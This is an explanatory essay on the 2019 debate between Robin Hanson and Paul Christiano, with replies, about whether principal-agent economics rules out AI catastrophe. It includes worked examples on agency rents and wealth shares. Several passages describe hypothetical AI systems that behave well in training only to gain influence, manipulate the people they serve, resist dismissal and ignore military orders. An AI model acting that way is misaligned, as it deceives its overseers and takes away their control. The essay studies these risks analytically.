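# Robin Hanson's "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?" and the replies to it

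## Christiano's scenario and the economics of delegation

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post published on 10 April 2019, the economist Robin Hanson disputes Paul Christiano's account of how artificial intelligence could go wrong. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had posted that account, *What failure looks like*, on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. It describes people gradually losing control of the world to AI systems that they themselves put to work. Hanson reads this as a claim about unfaithful agents, and he sees no reason in the economics of delegation to expect such extreme failures.

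Hanson and Christiano both wrote with an older scenario in mind, in which a single AI system improves itself so fast that it takes over the world before anyone can react. Hanson had argued against this idea for years, mostly with his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists posts by Hanson on AI going back to 2009. Christiano also doubts that failure will look like a sudden coup, and supposes that AI has spread widely through the economy before anything goes wrong. His scenario describes what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments under his post, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would manage this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

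### Part I: getting what you can measure

Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is better suited to persuading Bob than to helping him, because it searches an enormous range of possible actions for the ones that score well on some measure. Christiano argues that it will therefore widen the existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

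People will try to harness this power through proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want. At first, improving a proxy also advances the real goal, but later it stops doing so. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but the advisers around them eventually manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. Law enforcement reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.

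For a while people notice these problems and patch the proxies. But the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people delegate that too, to systems that again pursue something measurable. A country that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people are getting richer, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it has. Christiano remarks in the original post that in the short term the forces taking control away from people look much like corporate lobbying or "principal-agent problems in human institutions", so he used the economists' term before Hanson took it up.

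Tobias Baumann, one of the commenters, asked why AI should make any of this worse, since human organisations already chase what is easy to measure and a system with general intelligence ought to be able to pursue the other goals too. Christiano granted that nothing about AI as such makes it better at measurable goals. He was describing machine learning as he knew it, which tries many things and does more of what works. Part I therefore depends on a forecast about where machines will be strongest relative to people, and a reader can accept the logic but reject the forecast. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah somewhat expected that people would use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning, and so solve Part I by default.

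### Part II: systems that seek influence

In Part I the problem lies in the goals that people set, while Part II concerns AI systems that have acquired other goals. Training tries out many policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that do well on the training objective. In a later comment Christiano gave the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It can work out that scoring well in training is the way to get them, so it scores well and training keeps it. An influence-seeking system, in his sense, behaves well for as long as good behaviour helps it gain influence. Some readers misunderstood the word "influence". An article in Vox took it to mean skill at swaying people, and Christiano explained that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

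Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its designers intend is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would arise by default.

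Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to root out once present. If people give more power to the systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain power. Detection works only while the detector can outthink the system it inspects. When AI systems outthink people, people have to automate the detectors, and training may have given those detectors the same tendency.

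Early on, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible-looking policy advice. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From then on the systems have less reason to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off the first breakdowns, and these set off others. Afterward, people are left with capable systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Christiano also sketches a quieter ending, in which military leaders one day issue an order that is ignored.

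Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a motive to police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. Ngo thought that scale mattered a great deal, because systems with the power of countries would find it fairly easy to act together against opposition, while systems with the power of companies would find it hard. When he later reread *What failure looks like*, he complained that it did not say whether the AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be irreversible, and he lowered his credence in the scenario. The complaint is fair, because the post explains why influence-seeking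 might arise and persist much more fully than it explains the final catastrophe.

### Principals, agents and what agents can keep

A principal is a person or body that delegates a task to an agent, which may be a person, firm or AI system. The agency literature, most of it in economics, studies such pairs. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (2001) reduce its subject to two ingredients: the agent's aims differ from the principal's, and the agent has private information. Both are necessary, because an agent who shares all the principal's aims will not misuse what it knows, and one with different aims but no private information will follow the contract, since the principal can see and punish every departure from it.

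The private information can be about what the agent does (economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard) or about what the agent knows, such as its own costs (hidden knowledge, or adverse selection). Christiano's investors face both, since they cannot watch their advisers or independently judge what the money achieved. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the same vocabulary to AI systems that delegate to each other. They consider a supervising AI that hands out subtasks and cannot see all the text its subordinates have read, or the computation behind their answers.

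A principal that delegates work can lose value in two ways beyond paying the ordinary price for it. Agency rent is what an agent gains above the minimum it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure is the value the principal loses because the agent does not do exactly what the principal wants, whether or not the agent benefits. Hanson's post makes the same distinction.

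### A mine with an unseen miner

An invented example of a mine, with yields and odds like those in an illustration by Rauba and colleagues, shows the size of both. The mine yields either a good find worth 2,000 or a poor one worth 500. The chance of a good find is 2/3 if the miner makes an effort, which costs him the equivalent of 40, and 1/3 if he doesn't. The owner sees what he finds but not how hard he worked. She cannot pay him a negative wage, and his best alternative is worth 0 to him. Both care only about average payoffs and know the odds, and a court will enforce any contract they sign.

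The mine yields 1,000 on average without effort and 1,500 with it. Effort adds 500 and costs 40, so the owner wants it. If she could observe his effort, she would pay him 40 on condition that he worked, and keep 1,460.

Since she cannot see it, she has to pay for results. Suppose she offers a bonus *b* for a good find and nothing for a poor one. The miner works if

(2/3)*b* − 40 ≥ (1/3)*b*,

which means that *b* must be at least 120. (At exactly 120 he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he works.) He collects the bonus two times in three, so his expected pay is 80. The effort costs him 40 and he would have taken the job for that, so the other 40 is agency rent. The owner keeps 1,420.

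The miner earns a rent because he can get the bonus by luck without working. If he loafs, he still makes the good find one time in three, so a bonus of 120 is worth 40 to him on average. To get him to work, the owner must leave him at least as well off as if he loafed, so his average gain must be at least 40.

In 2020 Wei Dai asked why poor monitoring should produce any rent, since agents competing for a job ought to bid it away. His doubt was well founded, because hidden effort alone is not enough to produce rent. Suppose the owner can also impose fines, and she pays the miner 80 for a good find and charges him 40 for a poor one. If he works, he expects (2/3)·80 − (1/3)·40 = 40, which just covers his effort. If he loafs, he expects (1/3)·80 − (2/3)·40 = 0. His incentive to work is the same as before, but he no longer expects to gain by loafing, so he earns no rent.

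| Arrangement | Pay for a good find | Pay for a poor find | Owner keeps, on average | Miner's gain, net of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no effort | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Visible effort | 40 | 40 | 1,460 | 0 |
| Bonus, no fines | 120 | 0 | 1,420 | 40 |
| Bonus and fine | 80 | −40 | 1,460 | 0 |

Laffont and Martimort prove the general result. Write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the chance of success without and with effort, *c* for the cost of effort, and *L* for the most that the principal can take from the agent after a failure. When the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal wants the effort, the rent is

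*p*₀*c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) − *L*,

or zero if that is negative. For the mine it comes to 40 − *L*. A miner with nothing to forfeit earns the full 40, one who can lose 15 earns 25, and one who can lose 40 earns no rent. Economists call this a limited-liability rent. What produces it is the combination of hidden effort and an agent whom the principal cannot punish enough.

A rival who offers to take the job for a bonus of 100 doesn't help the owner, because at that bonus he would gain more by loafing, and she can work that out. He could eliminate the rent by paying her 40 in advance for the job, but only if he had 40 to spare. With more money, he could buy the mine for 1,460. He would then work hard without supervision, since he would keep every extra unit of gold, and the owner would do as well as if she could see everything. But he would lose 960 whenever the find was poor, before counting his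 effort.

Few people would take that gamble without extra pay, and risk aversion is the other standard reason why hidden effort is costly to the owner. A risk-averse miner wants compensation for a contract that swings between 80 and −40. The owner has to pay it, but it only offsets the risk, so the miner is no better off than if he had stayed at home. Laffont and Martimort show that this cost rises with the agent's risk aversion and falls as output becomes a better guide to effort.

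Hidden knowledge also yields rents, even when the owner can see effort perfectly. Suppose some miners would do the work for 20 and others only for 40, and only the miner knows which he is. To be sure that any miner she hires will work, the owner has to offer 40, so those who would have accepted 20 gain an extra 20. Fining poor finds would not help her here, because nobody is shirking.

So far the mine has produced as much as it could, and what the owner lost because effort was hidden and the miner couldn't pay fines went to the miner. Agency failure can also occur when the miner earns no rent. This happens if effort is again unseen and there are no fines, but a good find is worth only 680. Effort then adds (680 − 500)/3 = 60 to the average yield and costs the miner 40, so an owner who could see it would pay for it and keep 580. To induce unseen effort, she must still offer the bonus of 120,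 which costs her 80 on average, more than the 60 that effort adds. She therefore offers no bonus, the miner doesn't make the effort, and she keeps 560. She is 20 worse off than with visible effort, and the miner gains nothing. The same happens whenever a good find is worth more than 620 and less than 740. Effort is then worth more than it costs, but the owner rationally does without it.

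## Hanson's argument that smarter agents need not be worse agents

The mine owner loses 40 out of an average yield of 1,500 because she cannot watch the miner work. Hanson expects people to lose something to AI agents for the same reason, but in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he disputes that the loss will grow into a catastrophe as the agents become more intelligent.

Hanson first sets aside an older worry, that AIs could eventually control most capital. People who use an AI that consumes real resources have to pay for it, as they would pay any agent. Depending on how markets and property work, AIs might save what they earn and build up capital. They could gain control of most of it by being more useful than people, without deceiving anyone. Hanson calls this concern well known and distinguishes it from Christiano's, which he takes to be about unfaithful agents.

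### How fast the losses would have to grow

Hanson finds it easy to believe that rents and failures grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. If people do twice as much and get twice the value, they would also lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and their agents would gain about twice as much in rents. He thinks the same could plausibly hold as AI systems become more capable.

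Doubling every sum in the mine example illustrates his point. The average yield with effort rises to 3,000, the miner's cost of effort to 80, and the bonus needed to make him work to 240. His rent doubles to 80, and the owner keeps 2,840, twice what she kept before. In the variant where she gave up on inducing effort, her loss also doubles, from 20 to 40.

For this mine, assuming that the rent grows in proportion to the yield is, if anything, pessimistic. The rent depends on the miner's cost of effort and on how well the find reveals that effort, but not on the gold's value. If only the yields doubled, the rent would stay at 40. But the rent would grow faster than the yield if the penalties didn't keep up. A miner who can lose 20 earns a rent of 20, and if every sum except that possible loss doubled, his rent would triple to 60.

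Christiano, as Hanson reads him, needs something far steeper. Rents and failures must grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people end up worse off than they were with less capable systems, and disastrously so. In the doubled mine, the miner's rent would have to rise from 40 to more than 1,500 before the owner kept less than she did at the start. She would never agree to that, because she could offer no bonus and keep 2,000. (This protection depends on her knowing the odds, and critics of Hanson object to exactly that kind of assumption.)

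### What makes agents hard to manage

Hanson next turns to what researchers have learned about the difficulty of delegation. By his account, it tends to be harder when:

- principals and other agents can see less of what the agent knows and does;
- information about outcomes is noisier;
- the link between effort and outcomes is noisier;
- agents and principals are more impatient and more averse to risk;
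- agents are more unique, so that they are harder to replace or compare;
- principals can threaten more extreme outcomes;
- agents can coordinate more easily with each other.

The item on threats is odd. In the mine example, the owner's power to impose a fine removed the miner's rent, so delegation should be harder when principals can threaten less. Hanson doesn't explain the item, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

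The agent's intelligence is not on Hanson's list. He writes that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". His claim is that intelligence by itself does not make agents harder to manage. If more intelligent agents are also better at hiding what they do, or at coordinating with each other, then his list implies that they will be harder to manage.

Hanson supports this claim by pointing out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational. Such agents reason correctly in every situation, so they are in effect infinitely intelligent, yet these models typically produce only modest rents and failures. The miner is such an agent. He works out exactly when loafing would benefit him, and more intelligence would not improve his calculation, but he gains only 40.

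Hanson gives the example of a very rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would on average do worse by choosing a more capable adviser, or that the child would be harmed if the available advisers generally improved. He finds it even less obvious that the most intelligent advisers possible would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspects the opposite. The example works well because the child is plainly less able than the advisers, whereas the owner of the mine can match the miner's reasoning.

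### The burden of argument

Hanson acknowledges that none of this rules out Christiano's scenario, since something special about the relation between people and AI might still justify the fear. But he thinks anyone who believes this case is radically different from those researchers have studied should have to argue for it. To show how much research there is, he notes that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

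After reviewing the agency literature for what it implies about AI risk, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson wrote in 2020 that Hanson saw strong evidence in it against high rents. Hanson corrected them, saying he had claimed only that the literature gives no reason to expect such rents.

Hanson's evidence can support only the weaker claim. If economists had often compared agents of different intelligence and found no difference in their principals' losses, that would count heavily against Christiano, but Hanson's post describes no such comparison. It relies mainly on models in which every agent is perfectly rational, so intelligence never varies. Such models can show that a very intelligent agent need not ruin its principal, but no number of papers using them can show how losses change as agents become more intelligent.

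Hanson had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden AI takeover, which both men call "foom". He said it did not fit what economists know about growth. Most innovations have been small and spread across many industries and places, and most of the world has gained from even the largest. The one important exception he allowed was that humans displaced other species that could not share innovations well. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky replied that a deep conceptual analysis showed why this time would be different.

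Hanson had more direct evidence for his appeal to growth. In an interview on 5 September 2019, published by the research group AI Impacts as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he mentioned records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in performance make up only a small part of the total improvement. He also pointed to academic papers, where the few most cited receive a fairly small fraction of all citations. These are measurements of past innovation, and AI may not follow the same pattern. Hanson offered no comparable measurements of how principals fare as their agents become more intelligent.

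### Whether it was too early to work on the problem

Hanson ends the post with a separate claim that even if AI agents do cause unusually severe problems, that would not justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knows the details. He compares this to worrying about cars, television or nuclear weapons in the year 1000.

Hanson expanded on this in the interview, arguing that anyone who wants to act early needs a special reason, because people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it. Foom would be such a reason, because people could influence the system only before it appeared, and nobody could say when that would be. Hanson did not see such a reason in Christiano's scenario. When the interviewers suggested building up a field of researchers in advance, he said that the time to build a field is just before you need it. He asked them to imagine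 people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy.

How early that is depends on how far off AI is. According to the AI Impacts summary, Hanson thought it was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. One reason was that earlier waves of excitement about AI had also rested on impressive demonstrations. He also distrusted researchers' estimates of 40 or 50 years for AI in general. He put more weight on their reports of progress in their own specialities over the previous 20 years, because there they were well aware of the remaining obstacles.

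The distribution of possible dates matters as well as the average. If AI will arrive in a single leap, on average two centuries from now, with the same chance of arriving each year, then the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But he expected AI to arrive through many small advances, in which case the date would vary much less around the average and an early arrival would be far less likely.

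Hanson wanted some people to work on AI risk, because somebody has to work on a problem to judge whether the time has come to work on it. He thought a dozen people could be enough for this, and that a hundred might be justified if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He was more concerned that AI risk took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future.

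By late 2026 the estimate of at least a century looks much too long. AI agents already do a good deal of skilled work with little supervision, and many forecasters expect much larger changes within years or decades. In a podcast interview on 2 July 2026, *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for considering a broad range of dates, but he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. Hanson had said in 2019 that past experience would be a poor guide if the tools and problems of AI research changed in kind, and they did so soon afterwards.

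The comparison with the year 1000 has held up even worse. People then were more than nine centuries away from nuclear weapons, whereas S. Phelps and R. Ranson were testing commercial language models for principal-agent conflicts in July 2023, four years after Hanson's post. According to a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. By Hanson's own rule, 2019 was a sensible time to start building a field. He could still be right that much of the abstract work done before these systems existed was of little use.

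### What Hanson has said since

Hanson restated his case for waiting in June 2022 in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, where he complained that people in the debate had stopped engaging with him years before. The forum post *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes his conclusion that the deeper issue is change in general. He writes that people have had similar fears about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition too freely.

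The arrival of ChatGPT did not change Hanson's view much. In *AI risk, again* (March 2023), he responded to people who said that such a system might have killed everyone. Based on earlier economic revolutions, he expected the next one to take roughly a decade, which he thought would leave plenty of time for the usual testing of large computer systems to reveal problems. A month later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), published in Quillette, he again criticised people who want strong guarantees now instead of waiting until they understand the problems better.

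In the same essay, Hanson puts the probability of foom at much less than one percent, arguing that the scenario combines too many rare things, such as a sudden large advance that improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project. He also doubts that owners who test a valuable system heavily would fail to notice a radical change in its goals. In the LessWrong discussion *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, a reader complained that Hanson had ignored the main argument against waiting, which is that people may get only one critical attempt at controlling a very capable system. Hanson's low estimate for foom is a partial answer, but Christiano's scenario also ends with an irreversible loss of control, and it does not require foom.

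He also still forecasts that human-level AI is a long way off. In a later debate he said it could take a hundred years, extrapolating from the rate at which automation has replaced workers. He has come to expect a shrinking population to halt innovation. According to his blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, population will plausibly peak in about thirty years, and innovation may not recover for centuries unless cheap human-level AI replaces the missing people first. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he gives only "off chances" to human-level AI arriving before a decline he expects to start in about 40 years.

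The one precaution Hanson does want people to take early is insurance against machines suddenly taking most jobs. In his post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes splitting a diversified fund into two kinds of asset. One pays out if, say, the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, before a set date. Workers would buy this kind, and investors who doubted this would happen would buy the other. If the risk were 1% a year, insuring a wage of $30,000 would cost about $300 a year. He argues that the plan makes sense whatever the odds, because a smaller risk makes the insurance cheaper. The insurance would protect people's incomes, but it would not make AI agents more faithful.

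Hanson held the same view of agency in 2023 as in 2019, writing in Quillette that the economics literature on agency rents "so far offers no support" for the idea that rents grow with the gap in intelligence. He now said more about why failures should stay modest. He argued that the organisations that make AI systems, and their customers, suffer most of the harm when a system misbehaves, so they have good reason to monitor it and test it in unusual situations. He expected the worst failures to resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually do not threaten the rest of the world. He favoured extending liability law, and perhaps requiring insurance, where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation responsible.

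Hanson also came closer to Christiano by conceding that an AI may become freer to use its powers for its own benefit if its owners cannot easily track or understand its work. An intelligence gap is an obvious reason owners might not understand it. He also accepted that AIs could gradually become wealthier relative to people, partly through agency rents. People might then live comfortably but no longer be central to running their civilisation.

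## Whether modest losses to AI agents could still cost people control

Hanson had set aside the worry that AIs might come to control most capital. Christiano replied in the comments under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was close to what he had in mind. He had described people losing power until human values were one weak force among many, and he didn't see much difference between the two outcomes. Hanson had also taken him to predict that agency rents and failures would leave people worse off, and Christiano answered that property rights "aren't that secure". He thought the agency literature helps to estimate how much value people might lose to unfaithful agents, but is little help in working out what happens after that.

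In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report asking him whether his scenario implies extremely high agency rents. He said it doesn't, because ordinary rents make AI systems better off as a class and so give humans, until then the only superpower, a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. In his view, AI probably makes people richer too, unless they later lose a war or a race for scarce resources, but they lose some of their influence over the future even without a conflict. Carlier and Davidson accept this account. They point out that if an employee spends his earnings on a gun and later shoots his employer, agency rents don't measure the harm to her.

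Hanson rejected the correction, replying that Christiano's essay was plainly about agency failures, since it describes people getting what they measure instead of what they want, and machines that manipulate people while seeming to help them. He added that the fear of losing relative wealth is very old, while Christiano had presented his own worry as a newer one. In his September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said Christiano's reply had left him "kind of baffled". He said any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he didn't see why AI would do so on a larger scale or more suddenly, or why anyone should start work on it earlier.

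### What the original post supports

Hanson was wrong about one detail, since *What failure looks like* includes a remark in parentheses that none of its concerns are novel. It also contrasts wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, with effective control over resources, which is hard to measure. In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained that the main trouble with influence-seeking systems is that they eventually come into conflict with people, and are by then much more powerful, rather than that they do their assigned tasks worse.

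But Hanson had good grounds for his reading. The deceived investors in Part I get almost none of what they want from their advisers. By Hanson's definition that is an enormous agency failure, even if the advisers collect only ordinary fees. Christiano described a similar case in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He imagined someone with a fortune on paper whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. His 2020 statement about ordinary rents explains how AI systems could grow strong enough to matter, but it leaves out this failure to do what people ask.

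Carlier and Davidson also called Hanson's reading reasonable. The post says that people will be getting richer "for a while", which had suggested to them that things would later get worse in absolute terms. The researcher Ben Garfinkel seems to have read it that way too. He objected that people have pursued more and more proxies, with increasing intensity, since the industrial revolution, while life has kept getting better. His objection counts against the idea that heavier use of proxies makes people poor or miserable, but it is weaker against a loss of influence, because people can live better while deciding less. Humans also had no competitor during that period that could take over the decisions.

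### How a steady rent becomes a majority share

An invented example shows how modest rents could shift control. Suppose people own everything at the start, all wealth earns 10% a year, and people and AI systems reinvest all they earn. AI systems manage people's wealth and keep a tenth of the return on it. People's wealth then grows by 9% a year while total wealth grows by 10%. After *t* years people are 1.09^*t* times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen to (1.09/1.10)^*t*.

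| Years | People's wealth (start = 1) | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 50 | 74 | 43 | 63% |
| 76 | 699 | 700 | 50% |
| 150 | 411,000 | 1,207,000 | 25% |

After about 76 years, people are roughly 700 times richer and own half of all wealth. The AI systems never take more than a tenth of the return on people's wealth as rent, so the rent grows in proportion to the benefits, as Hanson expects. People still lose their majority of the wealth because the AI systems save the rent and earn a return on it.

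A smaller rent slows the fall in people's share of wealth but doesn't stop it. If the AI systems kept only a hundredth of the return, people would own half after about 760 years. Spending by people speeds up the fall. If they spent 3% of their wealth each year and the AI systems spent nothing, people would own half after about 43 years and would be only about 12 times richer than at the start.

AI systems could also overtake people sooner if they kept the best investments for themselves and so earned higher returns. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of industrialists, who started from a much smaller base than landowners but quickly overtook them because factories earned more than land and could expand much further. The landowners lost their leading position without anyone taking their land.

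Above all, the example assumes that AI systems can own or control what they keep. Carlier and Davidson quote Hanson and Christiano agreeing that this would not happen merely because AI became more productive. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. The owners of AI systems could likewise take most of the wealth the systems generate, leaving the systems only their agency rents. Christiano says that computers won't get rich just by becoming superhuman, but that agency rents would make them rich.

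This agreement weakens Hanson's distinction between the two worries. As long as people own the AI systems, rents are the main way those systems could build up capital, so the old fear about relative wealth also depends on agents being unfaithful, though only modestly. Carlier and Davidson add that a system switched off after each task can't easily carry its gains forward. One that persists might save money, win people over, or buy and run computer hardware.

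*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes on how people might lose power without a sudden takeover, questions whether AI systems would come to own capital. Competition doesn't seem to require them to, since an investor can let an AI make money without oversight and still own the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, rapid copying might push those wages down to subsistence, and people could tax anything above subsistence at more than 50%. In the example, if all the AI systems' income were taxed at 50% and the money paid out to people, people's share of everything would stop falling at about 91%.

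But people would have to be able to collect that tax, and legal ownership is worth little to someone whose AI system decides how to spend the money and lies about the results. The notes also describe how voters might stop wanting the tax. In that scenario, people come to think it's fine for AI systems to pursue their own preferences some of the time, and cautious investors have to use the same untrustworthy systems to keep their share.

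### The neighbouring kingdom

Christiano also answered Hanson's example of the rich child who needs advisers, which had left out what the neighbours would do with better advisers of their own. He said the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. The rivalry between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to understand, so the child has to defer more and more to advisers to keep up.

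Hanson replied that Christiano should offer a concrete model in which smarter agents leave both competitors worse off. Such a model is easy to construct. Suppose two kings compete for land worth 100 in total. They win 50 each if both rule alone or both delegate to clever advisers, but if only one delegates, he wins 80 and the other wins 20. Advisers keep a tenth of whatever their king wins, so a king who delegates alone keeps 72 rather than 50. The other king would then do better to delegate too, because he would keep 45 rather than 20. Both kings end up with 45, less than the 50 they had without advisers, but either would fall to 20 if he alone dismissed his.

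This result depends on the amount of land being fixed. If the advisers also made the land more productive, both kings would gain from having them once the land's total value passed about 111. So the model can support either side, depending on how much AI systems add to production and how much of their work merely helps one person, company or country get ahead of another. Ordinary economic growth favours Hanson's view, while Christiano's examples of war and races for scarce resources favour his own.

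Carlier and Davidson think economic models would support the worry about competition. A government at war might gain on average by delegating to an AI system it knows could do something catastrophic, even though humanity would be worse off. They see this as a question more for public economics, which studies harm to outsiders, than for agency theory.

In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano explained why people might not be able to take work back from AI. If nothing else gets things done as efficiently, many people would have to act together to give up AI, and they may disagree about whether anything is wrong. He asked Filan to imagine ten bad employees for every human, including the soldiers who take orders in most of the important militaries. These employees may have taken away people's power to dismiss them by the time people decide to do it.

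*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful because only a few governments and companies lead in AI. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate and warn them of danger. Truthful warnings would help a great deal, but Christiano's scenario begins with a failure to build AI that can be trusted to give them.

### Protectors who turned on their rulers

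Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, replied to Hanson in May 2019 with examples of real monarchs who lost power. His post *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* begins with Edward V of England, whose protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, now part of Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents working under strong institutions that punish them if they go too far. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems too.

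In the mine example from the first section, the miner earns a rent of only 40 because a court will enforce the contract. If he could walk off with a find worth 2,000 and nobody could stop him, a bonus of 120 would not persuade him to hand it over.

Rohin Shah made a similar objection in the comments on Hanson's post. He guessed that the literature assumes norms, laws and institutions that limit what the principal can lose, and he doubted that they would hold against sufficiently powerful AI systems. Hanson granted that the literature usually doesn't model norms and laws, but he said that plenty of it doesn't assume enforceable contracts, and that researchers in law, sociology and political science use it too. He thought the complaint that the literature might have missed some important combination of assumptions sounded like an excuse for ignoring it.

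A commenter replied that a model's predictions may hold only where the law works, even if the model leaves the law out. This is a sound answer. The model of the mine, for example, has no variable for the strength of the courts, but its prediction of a small rent fails without courts. Work that drops the assumption of enforceable contracts would be more relevant, but Hanson did not report its findings about agents who can overpower their principals.

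A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that he had picked cases where advisers betrayed their rulers, and that such cases alone would be an argument against delegating anything to anyone. The relevant question is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Hanson likewise said that a few examples hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. Armstrong answered that he had used child rulers because Hanson did, and that he wanted an example of agency failure that economists seldom discuss.

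His examples show that a principal may lose everything to an agent who can seize power, but they can't show how often this happens, and nobody in the exchange counted such cases. Another reader thought averages were irrelevant because Christiano was concerned about the chance that at least one powerful AI would become dangerous.

Carlier and Davidson agree with Armstrong that most models assume enforceable contracts. They find this assumption plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if people use powerful AIs to enforce the contracts, but implausible if AI becomes so powerful so quickly that human institutions can't punish it. They also credit Garfinkel with the argument that if contracts with AI systems proved unenforceable, people would soon notice and stop using them.

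A commenter under their review doubted this. Deception could delay the discovery until it was too late. People might also carry on despite knowing they couldn't enforce a contract, because the losses were small compared with the benefits. One would expect this in Christiano's scenario, where people are getting richer and their rivals are using AI too. Garfinkel's argument works best for failures that are early, visible and costly to the person who delegated the task.

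Carlier and Davidson think Hanson's critique fails mainly because the rents in Christiano's scenario are not unusually high, and they give enforceability less weight. They prefer Hanson's suggestion that people who think about strange futures should look for similarly strange cases in the past. This led them to consider cases from military security, such as guards who assassinated national leaders and protectors who killed kings. They think such cases are closer to many AI scenarios than the usual economic models are, and they propose studying what made betrayal more likely and how rulers guarded against it. Such a study could also supply the missing base rate.

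### Whether a comfortable retirement is enough

Christiano's doubts about property rights applied especially to space, where such rights are very weak. He had no strong view on how likely outright war was, but he thought people would probably lose their influence over the stars if AI systems greatly outcompeted them, even as human output grew. Hanson replied that people haven't bothered to define rights in space because they can hardly use them yet, and will work harder to define and protect them once they matter. Property rights have often developed this way, but by the time rights in space matter, AI systems may have a large say in defining them.

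In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson explained why he expected property to protect people. He compared a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who obey the law and respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

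Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends a similar view in an interview with Daniel Filan, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they have something to lose if property stops being safe. As an example, he says the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, but don't because everyone would then wonder who was next. Filan objected that AI systems could distinguish productive owners from unproductive ones and take property only from people. Assadi answered that today's productive systems will themselves become obsolete as AI progress continues, so they have reason to oppose a rule that allows taking property from the unproductive. The argument is weaker if progress stops, or if AI systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely while people cannot.

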